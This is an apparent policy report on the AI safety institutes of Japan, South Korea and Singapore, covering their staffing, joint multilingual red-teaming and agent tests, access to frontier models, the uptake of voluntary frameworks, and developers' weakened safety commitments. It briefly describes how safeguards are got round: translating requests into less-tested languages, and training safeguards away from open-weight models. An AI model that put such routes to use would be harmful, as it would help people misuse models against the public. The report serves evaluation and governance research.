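Japan's institute, J-AISI, opened in February 2024, two months after Prime Minister Fumio Kishida ordered its creation. Its secretariat is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which answers to METI and the Digital Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies and five research and technology bodies take part (J-AISI, 2026). The institute has no statute of its own. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) calls it a "virtual organization" whose members work under different information policies, and says the institute's many layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly.

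Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers on 19 December 2025 to aim for 200 staff at Japan's AI safety institute, as in Britain, but this target has no deadline. The roadmap in the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026) sets targets of 60 staff in the financial year ending March 2027 and 100 two years later, and goes no higher. A draft of the first Basic Plan had called for the staff of roughly 30 to double "immediately", according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. The institute had 31 staff in April 2026, including people who also worked for IPA or the research institute RIKEN.

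Ministries planned to lend J-AISI another 13 officials by about July, three of them for security work. Engineers are harder to get, because Japan has too few AI specialists and civil-service rules limit what the institute can pay. The ruling party has asked the government to let the institute pay more.

J-AISI's funding has grown faster than its staff. The institute received 380 million yen in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 and 8.8 billion yen, about 23 times as much, in the one for fiscal 2025. The larger sum also pays for research on robots that work alongside people. A supplementary budget is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff because another one isn't guaranteed. In April, the Cabinet Office was still considering how to give the institute stable funding. According to the Cabinet Office, the British institute started with £100 million, has about 200 staff, including 90 technical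 experts, and has privileged access to leading models.

South Korea opened its institute on 27 November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded laboratory, with plans for about 30 staff. Article 12 of the AI Basic Act now gives it a legal basis by allowing the science minister to run an institute that analyses AI risks, develops evaluation methods and supports the safety work that Article 32 requires. This legal basis is firmer than J-AISI's, but only the ministry can investigate companies or issue orders.

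In May 2024, Singapore made an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, its AI safety institute. The centre had opened two years earlier with S$50 million for research on trustworthy technology in general. It works closely with IMDA but has no statute of its own and no regulatory powers.

### What the institutes have tested

In April 2026, the Cabinet Office said J-AISI lacked the people and equipment to build evaluation tools or test models itself. It said the institute did not look for backdoors or deliberate malfunctions in AI, and had ended up producing only guides for companies.

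The first of J-AISI's two main guides covers what companies should evaluate, such as toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy and security. The second explains how to red-team their own systems, from planning an attack to carrying it out and reporting the results. In March 2025 J-AISI expanded both, adding examples for systems that handle images as well as text, and detailed procedures from a trial on a prototype.

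In September 2025, J-AISI released a free tool that combines the guides' advice with test questions, so that companies do not have to write their own. NEC and other contractors developed the tool. Japan's National Institute of Informatics built a dataset for making Japanese-language models safer, which J-AISI gave to other countries. The Osaka supermarket chain could use the tool to test its hiring chatbot, but like Singapore's Starter Kit, the tool was not designed to test whether a frontier model can attack a power grid.

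Some of the new money will fund the kinds of work J-AISI already does. METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026) sets targets of three datasets, one evaluation program, a certification scheme, and one guide and one tool for the newest AI systems, such as agents. J-AISI could meet all of these targets without testing any frontier model for dangerous abilities.

The Cabinet Office's roadmap is more ambitious. J-AISI would first build a test environment, then by fiscal 2028 evaluate whether models can help people make chemical or biological weapons, deepfakes, or copies of protected works. It would start with language models and move on to agents and robots. This order is sensible, but developers will keep releasing models in the meantime. Anthropic released three versions of its cyber-capable Mythos model between April and September 2026 alone.

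The Korean institute has already compared models. In December 2025 the science ministry announced the results of a test that the institute had run with the Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards and testing body. The testers gave Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5 two sets of questions. One set covered risks such as violent and discriminatory language, and the other, which the institute supplied, covered misuse in areas such as weapons and security. Kanana scored better than similarly sized versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral's Mistral 0.3.

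The second set of questions is closer to catastrophic risk than anything in the Japanese guides, but all three models were small, and the two foreign ones were more than a year old. A model may also score high either because it refuses to help with a weapon or because it does not know how, and a tester who records only whether the answer was safe cannot tell which. The difference matters when a developer trains a more capable successor with the same safeguards.

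Singapore has specialised in evaluating models across languages and cultures. In late 2024 IMDA ran a red-teaming challenge with more than 300 participants from nine Asian countries. They tried to get four models (Claude, Llama, Cohere's Aya and Singapore's own SEA-LION) to produce stereotypes about sex, religion, nationality and class, both in English and in their own languages. They succeeded more often in the regional languages. According to the law firm Rahmat Lim's *Singapore announces new AI safety initiatives* (2025), the organisers also wanted a consistent method that testers in other countries could use. J-AISI took private Japanese security companies to a later round in January 2026 to learn from the attacks.

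### Ten languages and two kinds of judge

The three institutes also test models with foreign colleagues. Their network first met in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom currently coordinates it.

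| Exercise | Models | Design | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, late 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | American, British and Singaporean testers measured academic knowledge, hallucination and multilingual ability. | Small differences in method could change the scores. |
| Second, reports in February and June 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both open-weight | Testers put more than 6,000 translated prompts to the models in ten languages and five categories of harm. | Safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and automated judges were not equally reliable in every language. |
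| Third, July 2025 | Several open- and closed-weight models, running as agents | One group tested data leaks and fraud, and the other cyberattack tasks. | The testers mainly reported problems of method. |

Singapore led the second exercise with Japan's help. According to Rahmat Lim, it covered ten languages (Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu) and five categories, which were violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, privacy and jailbreaking (using prompts to get around a model's safeguards). Both a language model and people judged the answers, which is how the testers discovered that the automated judge was sometimes wrong. A government that relied on automated scores alone could have overestimated a model's safety in a language that few of its testers read.

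These results matter outside the countries where people speak these languages. Suppose a model refuses 99% of requests for attack code in English but only 90% in Kiswahili. Criminals who speak no Kiswahili could use translation software and get an answer ten times as often. An evaluator in London who tests only in English would miss this weakness.

The network's third exercise tested agents, which brought it closer to the power grid case, because an attacker would probably use an agent that can run commands and try again after a failure. Testing agents is harder than scoring answers, since testers have to decide which tools to give the agent, how long to let it work and how to treat failures caused by faults in the test. The British-led group on cyberattacks used public benchmarks, which made the work easy to share. However, a developer may have trained its model on the same tasks, and the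 tasks do not reproduce any particular country's control systems.

The Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 people, 日本時事新聞 reports. The South Korean institute presented its work on model evaluation and on multimodal red-teaming, in which testers attack a model with pictures or sound as well as text.

### Three levels of access

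What testers can learn about a model depends on their access to it. At the lowest level, they use the public interface, as any customer can. At the next level, the developer agrees to let them test a model before release, but decides which version they get, how long they have it and what they may publish. At the highest level, the law requires the developer to give access, as EU law now does when the European Commission demands it.

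Suppose a tester at J-AISI pays for access to an American model and asks it 200 times for code that would open the circuit breakers at a substation, and it refuses every time. The tester has learned that the model's safeguards blocked those 200 requests, but not whether the model could write the code for someone who bypassed the safeguards. To find out, the tester needs a version without safeguards, which only the developer can provide.

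Open-weight models are an exception, because a tester can download one and train away its safeguards, as a criminal would, without asking permission. A small institute could therefore evaluate these models thoroughly today if it had the computers and the skills.

| Institute | Public interface | Pre-release access by agreement | Legally required access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes, for models on sale in Japan | Memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, with no published promise of access | None |
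| South Korea | Yes, for models on sale in Korea | A memorandum with OpenAI, with no published promise of access | None for the institute, though the ministry can demand documents and inspect companies |
| Singapore | Yes, for models on sale in Singapore | None apparent | None |

Japan's institute signed its memorandum with Anthropic on 29 October 2025. The two agreed to exchange information and best practices on how companies can evaluate a model's capabilities, limitations and risks, according to J-AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025). The 29 May 2026 memorandum with OpenAI is more tentative. It aims to "explore opportunities for cooperation" on safety evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity (J-AISI, *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。*, 2026). The institute's list of its international work, *活動(International)*, includes no similar document with Google.

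The Korean institute signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI in June 2026. The two will share methods and benchmarks for high-risk uses of AI and exchange technical information, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026). Such exchanges can improve testers' skills, but they can go on for years without giving an institute access to an unreleased model.

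In December 2025 Japan's ruling party proposed that developers worldwide should commission J-AISI to evaluate frontier models before release. The April roadmap narrows the proposal to new products from companies that have signed memoranda. Anthropic and OpenAI may well agree to these evaluations, but the published terms do not oblige them to.

Pre-release testing can reveal a lot about what a model can do. In April 2026, British testers reported that a preview of Claude Mythos was the first AI system to complete their simulated cyberattack. It also succeeded almost three-quarters of the time on tasks that no model could do a year earlier, according to MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026). A Japanese grid operator that read these results in April had several months to prepare for an attack in January.

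### Access that others can withdraw

Such arrangements proved fragile later in 2026. In June the United States temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect banned foreigners from using either model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Foreign evaluators can therefore lose even public access. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners, and reportedly withheld it from the British institute.

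On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the British would not get the two companies' new models for testing either. Britain's AI minister later confirmed that the country would keep its early access, following reports that the White House had restricted it (*UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*, Japan Today). If access was in doubt even for the largest and best-connected institute outside the United States, J-AISI cannot safely rely on a memorandum that only mentions exchanging views.

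Ha Jung-woo, the vice-chair of South Korea's presidential AI strategy committee, concluded that the country must be able to build frontier models itself. He warned in August that export controls could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Korean evaluators could practise on Korean models with full access and help from nearby engineers. But testing those models would not show what a stronger American model can do, and criminals will use whichever model suits them best.

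Japan also plans to make a more modest request, asking American AI companies for early access to data on software vulnerabilities, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*. This data could be more useful to a grid operator than access to the model. Engineers can repair a known flaw in their control software without access to the AI that found it, but they depend on the AI company to look for flaws in Japanese systems and report them promptly.

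### When an evaluator finds a danger

Under the second Basic Plan, of July 2026, J-AISI is to produce evaluations of frontier AI and incident reports. It is also to assess how well models can carry out and defend against cyberattacks, test whether safeguards work, and help share information in a crisis. The AI Strategic Headquarters will gather the findings for ministries to use in their rules.

The link to ministries is weak. In the English version of the plan, Japan's Cabinet Office promises a mechanism to encourage ministries to "voluntarily inspect and review" their rules, so a minister could read that a model can attack substations and decide to do nothing. A stronger mechanism would require the responsible ministry to reply in writing within, say, 30 days, and to give reasons if it does not act.

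If J-AISI discovered that a model already on sale could exploit a flaw in a regional grid's substation controllers, it would have several options.

- It can tell the developer, which may strengthen the safeguards or may dispute the result.
- It can tell the National Cybersecurity Office and other security bodies, with which the April paper wants it to share information on AI incidents. They can warn the grid operator.
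- It can tell other members of the network, whose grids may use the same controllers.
- It can help officials question the developer under Article 16, though the developer may refuse to answer.
- It can publish a warning, which would reach operators it does not know about but also tell criminals which model to use.

J-AISI cannot make the developer restore a safeguard or withdraw the model. The government could order safety measures under the planned amendment if the amendment covers the model and its provider.

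Warning the grid operator is probably the most useful of these steps, because it needs no cooperation from California. It works only if engineers can repair the controllers before January and J-AISI is allowed to share what it knows. An agreement for pre-release access could easily require secrecy, so it should let J-AISI alert national security bodies and the owners of systems at risk. J-AISI also needs staff whom the police and the defence ministry trust with a list of unrepaired flaws, which is one reason the Cabinet Office wants to use security clearances.

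The Korean institute would take its finding to the science ministry, which could order the developer to reduce the risk if the model fell under Article 32. Singapore's institute could alert IMDA and the cybersecurity authorities, but they have no AI law that would let them hold the model back.

None of these steps helps if the developer uses the dangerous model only internally. J-AISI can collect reports of foreign incidents through the network, and the April paper specifically mentions incidents that existing reporting channels miss. But another institute can pass on only information that it has and that the developer lets it share.

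### Are three small institutes worth having?

Sceptics have a good case. J-AISI had only a few dozen people in total in April, and they also write guidebooks for chief AI officers, draft industrial standards and attend summits. If they repeat a British test with less access and less computing power, they will probably learn less, and later. Anthropic wants each evaluation to count everywhere, which suggests that developers have limited patience for testers. A company that receives ten similar requests may turn down the smallest institutes first.

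But relying on others has become riskier. The American centre that assesses new models has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and some of its staff report to the White House. Even when Britain publishes a result, someone in Tokyo must understand it well enough to tell a minister whether it applies to Japan. People who have run such tests will do this better than those who have only read about them.

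Repeating a test also has some value because scores can depend on small choices of method, as the first joint exercise showed. A result is more believable if a second team reaches it with its own method. To repeat a British team's test, a Korean team needs access to the same model, which is easy to get for open-weight models and uncertain for the rest.

The small institutes can add most where they know something that larger ones do not. The clearest example is language, where Singapore has already shown that it can organise the work. Another is local industry. More than 30 organisations have joined J-AISI's working group on testing AI in practice, which covers subjects including robotics and health care, and the institute plans to collect examples of how companies use AI in power grids.

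It could go further and work with a grid operator to build a copy of a Japanese substation's control system, then let agents attack it. The results would show the operator which equipment to repair first, and British evaluators are unlikely to run such a test for Japan. Korean testers could do the same for Korean equipment, and the two teams could share testing software, successful attacks and computing costs.

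## Uptake: who follows voluntary frameworks

The safety institutes' guides, Japan's Guidelines for Business and Singapore's AI Verify have an effect only if companies choose to use them. Governments and industry bodies often report uptake with figures such as awareness rates and counts of members and signatures. These figures measure very different things, and almost none of them is evidence that a company has changed what it does.

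### Four levels of uptake

The Osaka supermarket chain with the hiring chatbot is aware of the Guidelines if its personnel manager has heard of them. It has stated that it adopts them if it writes on its website that it follows them. Its conformity is verified if an outsider has checked that it compares the chatbot's rankings of men and women. The Guidelines have reduced harm if the chain wrongly rejects fewer women than it would have without them.

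| Level | Evidence needed | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | A survey of randomly chosen companies | Surveys of companies that chose to answer |
| Statement of adoption | A dated public statement of which framework, version and parts the company follows | Reports under the Hiroshima Process and safety frameworks promised in Seoul |
| Verified conformity | An independent check of the company's records and systems | A few reviews that companies commission themselves |
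| Fewer harms | A comparison with similar companies that did not use the framework | None |

A company can reach one level of uptake without reaching the next. A chain can publish a statement and never look at the rankings. Another may check every month how men and women rank because its lawyer told it to, even though nobody there has heard of the Guidelines.

### Japan: most respondents know the Guidelines, fewer than half have used them

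The best Japanese figures come from a web survey that the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications ran between 15 October and 7 November 2025. It received 120 responses from 112 companies in five industry associations. In 81% of the responses, the organisation knew of the Guidelines, and in 35% it also shared or used them across the company. When asked about their own department, 46% said it had ever used the Guidelines or similar documents in its work on AI governance.

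The 46% figure gives equal weight to very different kinds of "use". One company rewrote its internal checklist whenever the ministries revised the Guidelines. At another, staff read the Guidelines aloud together at the start of each project, and other companies mentioned them in training materials. Rewriting a checklist probably changes a company's behaviour much more than mentioning the Guidelines in training materials.

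Awareness was 79% a year earlier, and use has grown since. But the 2024 survey covered only three of the five associations. The ministry later added two, including the AI Governance Association, whose members presumably care more about such guidelines than most companies do, so part of the growth may come from the change in sample.

The ministry gives no response rate, which matters more than the small sample. Suppose it invited 1,000 companies and 52 of the 112 that answered used the Guidelines. The true rate would be 5% if none of the 888 that didn't answer used them, and 94% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but companies that ignore the Guidelines have less reason to fill in a questionnaire about them, so the true rate is probably below the 46% found among respondents.

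The survey also provides little evidence about developers, who gave only ten of the answers. When respondents chose up to five priorities, 67 picked security, 18 picked keeping a person involved so that decisions stay fair, and 11 picked bias in the model. A company can evidently be aware of the Guidelines without looking for a fault like the one in the supermarket's chatbot.

Other Japanese surveys are larger but measure different things. In the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' 2026 white paper, 68.9% of respondents said that their company had a policy of using generative AI, either actively or in limited areas, up from 49.7% a year earlier. A company can have such a policy without having any safeguards. IPA, the agency that hosts J-AISI, surveyed 2,000 people who use AI at work because nobody knew how companies put transparency and accountability into practice. But it asked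 for their views on explanations of how AI behaves, and those views don't show what companies do.

No one has published a figure for verified conformity with the Guidelines. The government might have produced one through its inquiries under Article 16, but it has said only that some businesses refused to cooperate.

### South Korea: readiness for a binding law

Korean surveys measure readiness for the AI Basic Act, so they are only indirect evidence of whether companies follow voluntary frameworks. In the best-known survey, Startup Alliance, an organisation that supports Korean start-ups, asked 101 AI start-ups in late 2025 how far they had prepared. Only 2% had a plan for complying. The rest were split about evenly between those that did not know the Act well and those that knew it but had not prepared enough.

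The result is striking but easy to overinterpret. Some companies were sensibly waiting for the government to finish the enforcement decree. Many start-ups may have few duties under the Act and need little preparation. Startup Alliance represents companies that want lighter rules, and a low figure helps their case. Even so, the sampling bias would have to be enormous for the true share to be a comfortable majority rather than 2%.

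There seems to be no comparable survey since January 2026. The science ministry has no compliance rate to report either, because it is mostly holding off on investigations.

### Singapore and Southeast Asia: members, but no count of users

Singapore's figures mostly measure participation. More than 50 companies had shown interest in the AI Verify pilot by June 2023, when the AI Verify Foundation opened with more than 60 members. The foundation had more than 180 members by 2025. They include testing firms and consultancies that hope to sell services, and membership doesn't oblige anyone to test a product. The 30 applications tested through the assurance sandbox are better evidence of uptake because each involved real work, although the companies volunteered.

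Nobody can say how many companies use the toolkit itself. Companies do not have to tell IMDA when they run it, and a count of downloads would include students and people who opened it once.

According to IMDA's business surveys, the share of small and medium-sized companies using AI rose from 4.2% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2024, and the share of larger companies rose from 44% to 62.5%. No public survey appears to show how many of these companies follow the Model AI Governance Framework, although it has existed since 2019.

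Even less is known about the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which the Association of Southeast Asian Nations published in February 2024. It is a voluntary guide for companies and governments that closely follows Singapore's framework, and ASEAN extended it to generative AI in 2025. It includes examples from organisations such as the Indonesian ride-hailing company Gojek. These show that some companies already had similar practices when ASEAN wrote the guide, so they aren't evidence of what it changed. Nobody appears to have measured awareness, adoption, conformity or harm across the region.

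### The Hiroshima reports

There are few enough frontier developers that each one's participation can be checked by name. Since February 2025, the OECD has collected voluntary reports on how organisations apply the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, Japan's main contribution to international AI governance. By 30 November 2026, it had published 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026.

Japanese organisations wrote nine of the first group of reports and eight of the second. NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI and Rakuten reported in both years. The number of French organisations reporting rose from none to ten in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and helped launch a new version of the questionnaire, which suggests that government encouragement gets companies to sign up.

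It has worked less well on the developers that matter most for catastrophic risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft reported in both years, and Google was among the first reporters, according to the OECD (2025). Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers did not report in either year, and neither did Naver, LG, SK Telecom or any other large Korean model builder. The only Korean reporters are the private Fayston Preparatory School and a small organisation called By My Side Labs. Nobody from Singapore has reported.

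Pledges to report are weaker evidence of uptake than published reports. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use the new questionnaire, but six months later only about 20 of them had a report on its website. SoftBank, Preferred Networks and Amazon had reported in 2025 and pledged to do so again, but the website did not have their new reports. The French developer Mistral had pledged but never reported. These organisations may still report, since the OECD accepts reports at any time.

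The reports cover how organisations identify and manage risks, govern themselves, label AI-generated content and support safety research. The OECD analysed 20 of them and concluded that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated methods, including adversarial testing. According to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, participants also said that writing a report had helped them coordinate internally. That is plausible, and useful to the companies, but outsiders still have to rely on the companies' own accounts of what they do.

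Other reviewers were more critical. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, cites a review in which Bogen and colleagues found the first reports vague, inconsistent in scope and hard to compare or verify. The new version of the questionnaire replaces open questions with structured ones, separates developers from deployers, and includes questions about agents and systemic risks. However, a company could still describe its risk management without naming any risk it faces or explaining how it addresses that risk. For example, a developer could report who sits on its safety committee without disclosing that its model can attack a power grid.

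The OECD does not check the reports before publishing them, and it warns that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. The reports therefore show only that participants say they have adopted it. If Japan counts the reports towards its planned legal duties, as Anthropic has asked, someone in Japan will have to check them.

### What happened to the Seoul commitments

The region's other scheme is more demanding. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks setting out the level at which they would consider severe risks intolerable and how they would keep risks below it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not do this. Four more companies joined later.

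Twelve of the 20 signatories have published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an American organisation that evaluates AI models. Six have published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM has only summarised its existing practices. Of the two Korean signatories, Naver has published a framework, while Samsung's covers only AI that runs on its devices. No Japanese company signed.

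Kakao, SK Telecom, KT and LG AI Research are sometimes counted as signatories because they joined a different pledge at the same summit. That pledge committed companies to working with safety institutes and helping people identify AI-generated content, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Commitment to Responsible AI Development" ... Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'*.

If publication is the test, 60% of signatories did what they had promised, but the documents look much worse on close reading. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The score for each criterion could range from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment.

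| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

Naver scored very well on one criterion because its board or risk committee makes the final decision, but it scored 7% for identifying risks and zero for internal audit.

The benchmark behind these scores is deliberately demanding, and a company that combined the best parts of all twelve frameworks would still reach only 54%. The reviewers work for SaferAI and disclose that it helped write G42's framework, which placed third. They also judged only what companies had written, so a company's score may not match how careful it is in practice. For example, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them.

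The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses broader evidence, including research and a company survey, and grades safety frameworks separately. In July, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while Mistral failed. The institute campaigns against the race to build ever more powerful AI, and several of its seven reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers choose their own safeguards. Leaving that choice to customers is a poor defence against catastrophic misuse, since a criminal customer will choose none. The index covers no company from Japan, Singapore or South Korea.

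### Commitments that got weaker

A score also goes out of date when a company rewrites its framework. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Of 306 changes to existing commitments that altered what the company had to do, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers' explanations did not clearly identify 64% of the changes they accompanied, though for about half of these they mentioned the type of commitment involved. Companies were more open about the commitments they had strengthened.

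Naver's revision followed the same pattern. Zhu counted 11 commitments that Naver weakened, removed or moved, 4 that it strengthened and 9 that it added. Naver clearly announced 7 of these 24 changes. The first version survives only as an English summary, so some of the additions may already have been in the full original.

Language models did much of the coding for this study, and only Zhu checked it by hand. The least reliable part was judging whether a company had clearly announced a change. The finding that most changes weakened commitments held up better when different models repeated the work, and readers can check the examples themselves. For example, OpenAI had committed to enabling "external research and government access". The next version replaced this with a clause about outside testing that OpenAI can apply at its discretion, and OpenAI's list of changes did not mention the replacement.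 This is a significant loss for an institute in Tokyo or Seoul that has nothing firmer than a memorandum.

The best-known retreat came in February 2026, when Anthropic openly dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It argued that a company that pauses alone falls behind less careful rivals and loses its influence over safety. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the retreat. They still came to view the new policy fairly favourably, because they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company would have broken. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and promised regular risk reports that include some internal models.

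They may be right about honesty, but a government that had counted on the Seoul promise has still lost some assurance. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned their pause pledges. Anthropic's new policy omits cyber operations, which the old one listed as a capability under assessment, so a Japanese official worried about cyberattacks on the power grid would have to look elsewhere for assurances.

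Legislation has made some of these frameworks enforceable. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. But the developer may weaken the framework first if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This rule would take little effort to follow, and Japan or Korea could easily copy it.

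### A study that would settle the matter

If a ministry found that companies using its guidelines had half as many AI incidents as other companies, it still could not conclude that the guidelines were responsible, because companies that read guidelines tend to be larger and have more lawyers. Incident counts could also make the guidelines look less effective than they are, because a careful company looks for faults and finds them, so it may report more incidents than a careless one.

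A good study of whether companies follow the Guidelines is feasible for ordinary uses of AI. The Japanese ministry could list all companies above a certain size that use AI in hiring and pick 400 at random. Auditors, assigned and paid centrally as in the Gujarat pollution experiment, would inspect each company's records instead of asking whether it had "used" the Guidelines. If nearly all 400 took part, the estimated share of companies that conform would be accurate to within about five percentage points. The hard part would be getting companies to take part, so the ministry might need to pay them or promise not to punish them for what the auditors found.

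To measure harm, the ministry could randomly choose 200 of the companies to receive expert help with following the Guidelines now, and give the other 200 the same help a year later. Before the second group received help, the auditors would send every hiring system pairs of invented applications that differed only in a career break for raising children. If 30% of the systems in the second group marked the parent down, compared with 18% in the first because of the help, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would measure the combined effect of the Guidelines and the help, which is probably larger than the effect of publishing the Guidelines alone.

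Frontier developers need a different study because there are too few of them to sample. An evaluator could take one recent model from each of the twelve companies with a framework and ask for dated records showing whether the promised tests took place before release, whether any result crossed the company's own threshold and, if so, whether the promised safeguard followed. Naver would be a natural place for a Korean team to start. The records would show whether companies followed their frameworks, but not whether the frameworks prevent catastrophes. For that, the evaluator would also have to test whether the safeguards stop a skilled attacker.

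## Leverage over developers abroad

Developers have weakened their safety commitments with few consequences, and most of them work where Asian inspectors cannot go. A state can still have regulatory leverage, the ability to change a foreign developer's behavior through market access, supplies, procurement or cooperation. Japan, Singapore and South Korea all have some leverage, but it is better suited to getting documents than to stopping a model.

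### What refusal costs

A developer that cares only about money obeys a government's demand when

C < pF + qR

Here C is the cost of complying, F is the fine for refusing and p is the chance of having to pay it. R is the revenue the developer would lose by leaving the market, minus the cost of serving those customers, and q is the chance that refusing leads to its exit.

The table applies the inequality to one country at a time. For South Korea, it uses the actual maximum fine of 30 million won, about $21,000. Japan has not chosen its penalty, so the table assumes 100 million yen, taken as $650,000, which is the maximum fine for a company that disobeys an order under Japan's personal information law. The other figures, a 50% chance of either fine and a 10% chance of losing a market worth $500 million, are invented.

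| Demand | Cost of complying | Korean fine (expected loss $10,500) | Assumed Japanese fine ($325,000) | Loss of the market ($50 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a report already written for the EU | $10,000 | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| Write a separate report every six months | $200,000 | Refuses | Complies | Complies |
| Pay outsiders to test whether the model can attack a power grid | $5 million | Refuses | Refuses | Complies |
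| Delay the model worldwide for three months | $1.5 billion | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

On these figures, neither fine is large enough to justify the cost of a serious test to a developer. The threat of losing the market is, but even the certain loss of $500 million would not justify the worldwide delay. The top row is more encouraging, because a government needs hardly any threat when its request is cheap to meet.

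Real developers also care about their reputations, and some want rules, as Anthropic showed when it offered to give Japan regular risk reports. The inequality is most useful for predicting how a developer that doesn't want to cooperate will behave.

### Access to the market

South Korea has already used market access as leverage over an AI developer. In February 2025, after its privacy regulator raised concerns about how the Chinese company DeepSeek handled personal data, DeepSeek stopped new downloads of its app in Korea. It revised its privacy policy and restored downloads in late April, about ten weeks later, but the changes the regulator wanted were fairly easy to make. During the suspension, people who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still download DeepSeek's open-weight models. A developer that gives its weights away and sells nothing in Korea has no Korean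 revenue to lose.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford explains in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) why companies often follow EU rules worldwide. The EU has a large market, the political will to make strict rules, and officials who can enforce them. It regulates things that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. Companies also often find it cheaper to make one product for every market than a separate version for the EU, a condition Bradford calls non-divisibility.

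Japan has a large market, but it has few officials who can test a frontier model and no strict rules yet. South Korea's market is smaller, though OpenAI said in 2025 that it had more paying ChatGPT subscribers there than in any other country except the United States. The Korean law also requires large foreign companies to name a domestic representative, so officials know where to send an order. Singapore has only about six million people, so it would struggle to change a global product by threatening to block it.

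Non-divisibility matters a great deal for catastrophic risk. A company can label deepfakes for Korean users alone, but if Japan gets a developer to test a model for hacking ability or protect its weights better, every country benefits. However, such a demand can hurt the developer's business worldwide, as the delay in the table does, while Japan can threaten only the Japanese part of that business, so the developer may prefer to leave. In 2024 Meta withheld Llama models that handle images from the EU, a far larger market than Japan, because it considered the rules there unpredictable.

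If a developer left Japan, criminals could still use its model from another country to attack the Japanese power grid, and Japanese engineers would lose a tool for finding the grid's flaws first.

A government that threatens an American company must also consider how the US government will respond. In a joint statement on trade in November 2025, South Korea promised that its laws on digital services would not discriminate against American companies. A safety duty that applies to every sufficiently capable model should be compatible with that promise, but a Korean minister who blocked ChatGPT could still face US pressure over tariffs.

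### Government contracts

A government can attach conditions to what it buys. Japan's Cabinet Office reports that 180,000 government employees use AI through a shared service called GENAI. The office wants to keep the service from depending too heavily on any one company or model, which makes a threat to switch suppliers more believable. A contract to supply GENAI could require a developer to disclose its safety tests and to warn the government within a day of finding that its model could attack control systems.

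However, the sums are small. At a hypothetical price of $20 per employee per month, the whole service would be worth about $43 million a year, or 0.1% of the revenue of a developer earning $40 billion. A developer can also promise extra care for the version it sells to ministries without changing its other versions.

Even a much larger customer, the US Department of War, failed to impose its terms on Anthropic. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026. The company had refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic was defending its own restrictions, but a developer that wanted fewer restrictions could refuse a ministry in Tokyo just as firmly.

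### Memory chips, chemicals and data centres

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that trade gives a state power over a partner that would find it harder to stop trading. Before the Second World War, Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade and Bulgaria for about 1% of Germany's, so only Germany could threaten to stop trading.

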